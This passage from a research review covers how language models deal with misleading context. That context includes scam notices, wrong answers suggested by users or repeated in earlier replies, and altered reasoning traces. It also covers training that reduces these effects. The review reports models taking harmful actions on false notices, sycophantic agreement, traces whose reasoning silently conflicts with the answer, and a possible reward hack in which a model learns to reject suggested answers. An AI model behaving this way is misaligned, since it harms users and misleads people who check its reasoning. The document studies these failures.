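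Further tests suggest that the user's request affects harmful actions more than the model's distrust does. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, although legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

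A general warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its legitimate actions also fell, from 89% to 48%. If one harmful action is as bad as one missed legitimate action, the warning helps Gemini only when more than 0.41 / (0.22 + 0.41) ≈ 65% of notices are false. If a harmful action is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 16%.

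Fine-tuning had a larger effect, which depended on the examples. Kanaan and colleagues tested Llama on 204 archived scams and false claims, again asking for a rating first. The original model acted on 77.5% of them. After training only on genuine notices and the right actions, it acted on 97.2%, so correct examples alone made it easier to mislead. When the training also included false notices with refusals, the rate fell to 27.3%, while the model still completed 96.6% of legitimate requests. But without the rating question, the rate after the same training was 70.9%, and the result varied widely between runs.

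## Wrong answers and wrong steps already in the conversation

Prompt errors can come from the conversation itself as well as from false documents. A user may suggest a wrong answer, the model may have given one earlier, or it may make a mistake partway through its current reasoning trace. Because the model continues from what it has already written, its own mistake becomes a prompt error for everything that follows.

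Suppose Mia buys three pens at $4 each and pays with a $20 note, and the question is how much change she gets. A correct trace has two steps, 3 × 4 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8. A researcher changes the first step to 3 × 4 = 15 and has the model continue from there. There are three main outcomes:

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 20 − 15 = 5 | $5 |
| Corrected | Wait, 3 × 4 is 12, so 20 − 12 = 8 | $8 |
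| Silently bypassed | 20 − 12 = 8 | $8 |

Someone who checks only the final answer can't tell a correction from a silent bypass. The difference is visible in the trace, which after a bypass still contains a false step that conflicts with the answer.

### Suggested answers and repeated mistakes

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers in two ways. In one, the user asks for a solution and adds a wrong guess, introduced by "I think the correct answer is". In the other, the user has already asked the same question at least once, and the model appears to have given the same wrong answer each time. The user asks again without ever pointing out the mistake.

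They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which is a current model. The mathematics test had 43 questions about shapes, and the inserted answer was normally the model's own most common mistake:

| Model | No wrong answer | Two earlier wrong replies | Wrong guess from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
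| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

Nam and colleagues report an average relative drop of 38% in mathematics accuracy, or about 21 percentage points. The drop varied widely between models. After two earlier wrong replies, GPT-4.1 lost 64% of its accuracy and Claude lost 6%.

In coding, the average drop was 40%. Each model was tested on its own set of 50 problems that it had failed on its first try. This resembles the situation of a user stuck with faulty code, but the result may not apply to problems that a model normally solves. A relative drop can also look large when few answers were right to begin with.

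To measure the effect of repetition, the researchers gave three small open models six multiple-choice tests, with a randomly chosen wrong option as the earlier reply. These are the average scores:

| Earlier wrong replies | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 41.2% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 48.1% | 24.2% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 21.8% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 41.4% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 15.7% | 49.3% |

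One wrong reply cost the models 10% to 41% of their accuracy, and five cost them 24% to 62%.

In a test of seven small models on four-option science questions, 75% to 99% of their wrong answers matched an inserted wrong answer after it had been repeated ten times. Random choice among the wrong options would have matched it only a third of the time. The models seem to continue the pattern, as they do with wrong worked examples in a prompt. Repeating an answer, like copying a label, adds no evidence that it is right, and a person who hears the same question again might even suspect that the first answer was wrong.

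Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can't fully explain these results. The three larger models also gave yes-or-no opinions on 56 controversial claims. When the opposite opinion appeared as the model's own earlier reply, 28% of responses switched to it, compared with 18% when the user expressed it. Nam and colleagues count such reversals as pigeonholing too, along with a loss of variety after a correct example appears in the conversation.

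### Continuing from an altered trace

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests mistakes in a solution the model is still writing. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered them, for instance by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of" to "60% more than", and the original model continued from the altered version.

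In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate of $10 for overtime. The altered opening used 1.5 instead, which gave $15 an hour. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. Such corrections were far from universal:

| Model | School problems, unaltered | School problems, altered | Competition problems, unaltered | Competition problems, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
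| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, trained to write long traces and check their work. How well QwQ recovered from errors depended partly on the style of the opening. QwQ's score on altered school problems fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual self-checking.

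Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted much longer passages. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion weights trained on R1's traces. Each passage was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly changed version of the question, or a wrong solution from a weaker model.

When asked to judge these passages, most of the models recognised every kind except the wrong solutions. But when the same passages appeared at the start of a model's own trace, accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Models evidently don't always abandon a bad passage that they can recognise on request.

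Yang and colleagues examined 30 failures in which the largest model had received only the first tenth of an unrelated trace. In 28, it continued in the style of the unrelated reasoning. In 29, it rechecked details within that reasoning but not whether it was solving the right problem. After these short passages, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

R1 lost little accuracy in the experiment by Silver and colleagues, while these smaller related models often lost most of theirs. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the amount of wrong text probably matters too. Altering one step leaves much of the trace correct, whereas a complete wrong solution already includes a final answer that the model may only have to repeat.

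Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage helped most when the passage was a complete wrong solution or a solution to a changed question. In those cases, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points but reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction to look for and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

### When a wrong step changes the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often each of the three outcomes in the pen example occurs. They took 7,691 questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step in each trace, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

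| Test | Accuracy with no change | Carried forward | Corrected | Silently bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |
| All | – | 27.8% | 26.9% | 45.3% |

The overall self-correction rate of 27% is probably too high. A language model classified the unclear cases, and it was instructed to label a trace as a correction if it used the right number, even if it never mentioned the mistake. By that rule, the silent bypass in the pen example would count as a correction. Two people later reclassified 500 of the continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed that 86 of the 119 supposed corrections were silent bypasses. The sample deliberately contained many unclear cases, so it doesn't give a corrected overall rate.

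The model carried errors forward more often on tasks that were harder for it. Changing a number or an operator led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions from BIG-Bench Hard. The model may be able to solve an easy problem from the question alone, but in a long calculation it has to rely on the intermediate results. Changes early in the trace also did more harm than late ones, which fits this explanation because more steps depend on the early results.

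Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of change. But a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the two factors together explain only about 11% of the total variation, so difficulty is a poor guide to what will happen in a single case.

The true effect of difficulty may also be smaller than the table suggests. In the human check, 14 of 35 BIG-Bench Hard answers marked wrong were right, but a program had misread them. In a random sample, people found that the model had carried the error forward in none of 8 cases on GSM8K, 4 of 27 on MMLU and 6 of 25 on BIG-Bench Hard. The benchmarks are in the same order as in the table, but the differences are smaller and the samples are tiny.

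The GSM8K result is hard to reconcile with the one from Silver and colleagues, in which the larger Gemma 2 27B failed 88% of school problems after a change. Their models also kept more of their accuracy on the harder competition problems. The kinds of changes made may explain the discrepancy. Jia and Mu's most common change on GSM8K was to swap an operator. If 5 + 3 = 8 becomes 5 − 3 = 8, the model can still use the correct total in the next step. If "60% of" becomes "60% more than" and the result is recalculated, the model has no correct number to continue from.

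Nam and colleagues also tested whether models shown a wrong answer still solve the problems they otherwise solve reliably. They conclude that accuracy before and after seeing a wrong answer is only weakly related. This is true of GPT-4.1, which had rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22, where 1 would mean that the problems stayed in the same order when ranked by accuracy. But the correlations for Claude and Gemini were between 0.52 and 0.74, so these two models mostly remained best at the problems they had solved most reliably before.

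A silent bypass also matters to anyone who uses the trace to check the answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the traces of 12 open reasoning models and classed 49.7% of outputs as unfaithful, mainly because the reasoning and the answer took different positions without an explanation. But their definition of faithfulness also requires the inserted text to change the model's position. A model that pointed out the flaw and returned to its original answer would count as unfaithful, although most users would want it to do that.

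### Errors shown with their corrections

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. When the user had supplied the answer, the model corrected it. When the answer was in its own reply, the model simply stopped there. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

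blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the model recovers equally well from an error in the user's message and one in its own reply, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. The formula leaves out questions with no error, so this result doesn't show that a user's mistakes are harmless.

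The models often had the ability to correct the error. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own reply, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. Part of the problem may be that a reply with an answer looks finished, so the model ends it, whereas a user's message always requires a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

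The blind spot is probably smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have been unable to correct the rest.

Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data, which consists mostly of polished answers. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median counts were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference because reasoning traces are also much longer. Still, training only on polished answers gives a model few examples of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake.

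To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included errors and corrections:

| Test | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Accuracy after, error in own reply | Accuracy after, error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 61.9% | 67.8% |
| School problems | 97.1% | 34.7% | 36.3% | 55.6% |
| Harder problems | 88.9% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 29.5% |

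The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking rather than particular solutions. It still answered only 36.3% of the school problems correctly when the error was in its own reply. The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be small even when the model misses most errors.

Training on errors can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what follows them. One trace might contain "3 × 4 = 15. Wait, that should be 12", and another "3 × 4 = 15, so the change is $5". The first gives the model an example of correcting a mistake, while the second gives it an example of treating the mistake as right and building on it, as in fine-tuning on uncorrected wrong solutions. Both also train the model to write 15, unless the developer leaves that part out of the training targets.

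Training on corrections may also help explain a difference Jia and Mu found between two models. Llama 3.1 8B carried 62.8% of errors forward on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's traces carried forward only 2.7% and 16.8%, although it was less accurate than Llama on unaltered BIG-Bench Hard questions. The exact gap is uncertain because the models differ in other ways and the researchers kept only the longer answers from the second model.

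### Rewarding right answers after inserted mistakes

Nam and colleagues trained models to resist wrong answers without showing them any corrections. During RLVR, they put a wrong answer into the prompt and rewarded the model only for giving the right one. Compared with ordinary RLVR, which adds no mistakes to the prompts, this training improved accuracy by 43% when the tests included earlier wrong replies and by 60% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

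These are relative gains, averaged over three small models and two groups of tests. The 60% corresponds to a rise from 32.6% to 52.2%:

| Model | Tests | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Science and general knowledge | 12.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Social reasoning | 27.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Science and general knowledge | 29.9% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Social reasoning | 22.3% | 42.5% |
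| Qwen3 4B | Science and general knowledge | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Social reasoning | 40.4% | 61.0% |

Qwen3 4B, the most accurate of the three, gained nothing on science and general knowledge. Qwen2.5 gained a lot there, but much of that gain came from avoiding damage done by ordinary RLVR, the baseline, which had reduced its accuracy on one science test with wrong suggestions from 71.6% to 14.4%.

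A model can also earn rewards by learning that the answer in the prompt is always wrong. This may have happened with Gemma. After the new training, it scored 14.1% on hard four-option science questions when the prompt contained no wrong answer, but 33.8% when it had seen the same wrong answer three times. Guessing among the other three options would give 33.3%. The 14.1% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so its answers may also have had a formatting problem. If Gemma did learn to avoid whatever answer the prompt suggests, it would do worse when a user's suggestion is right.

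The training didn't reliably help models recover from their own mistakes. Given three attempts at each of the same science questions, Qwen3 4B scored 54.0% both before and after the training. Nam and colleagues note that keeping an answer the model can already produce is different from finding a new one after failing. An inserted mistake may be in a problem the model can easily solve, whereas its own mistakes tend to occur on problems that are hard for it.
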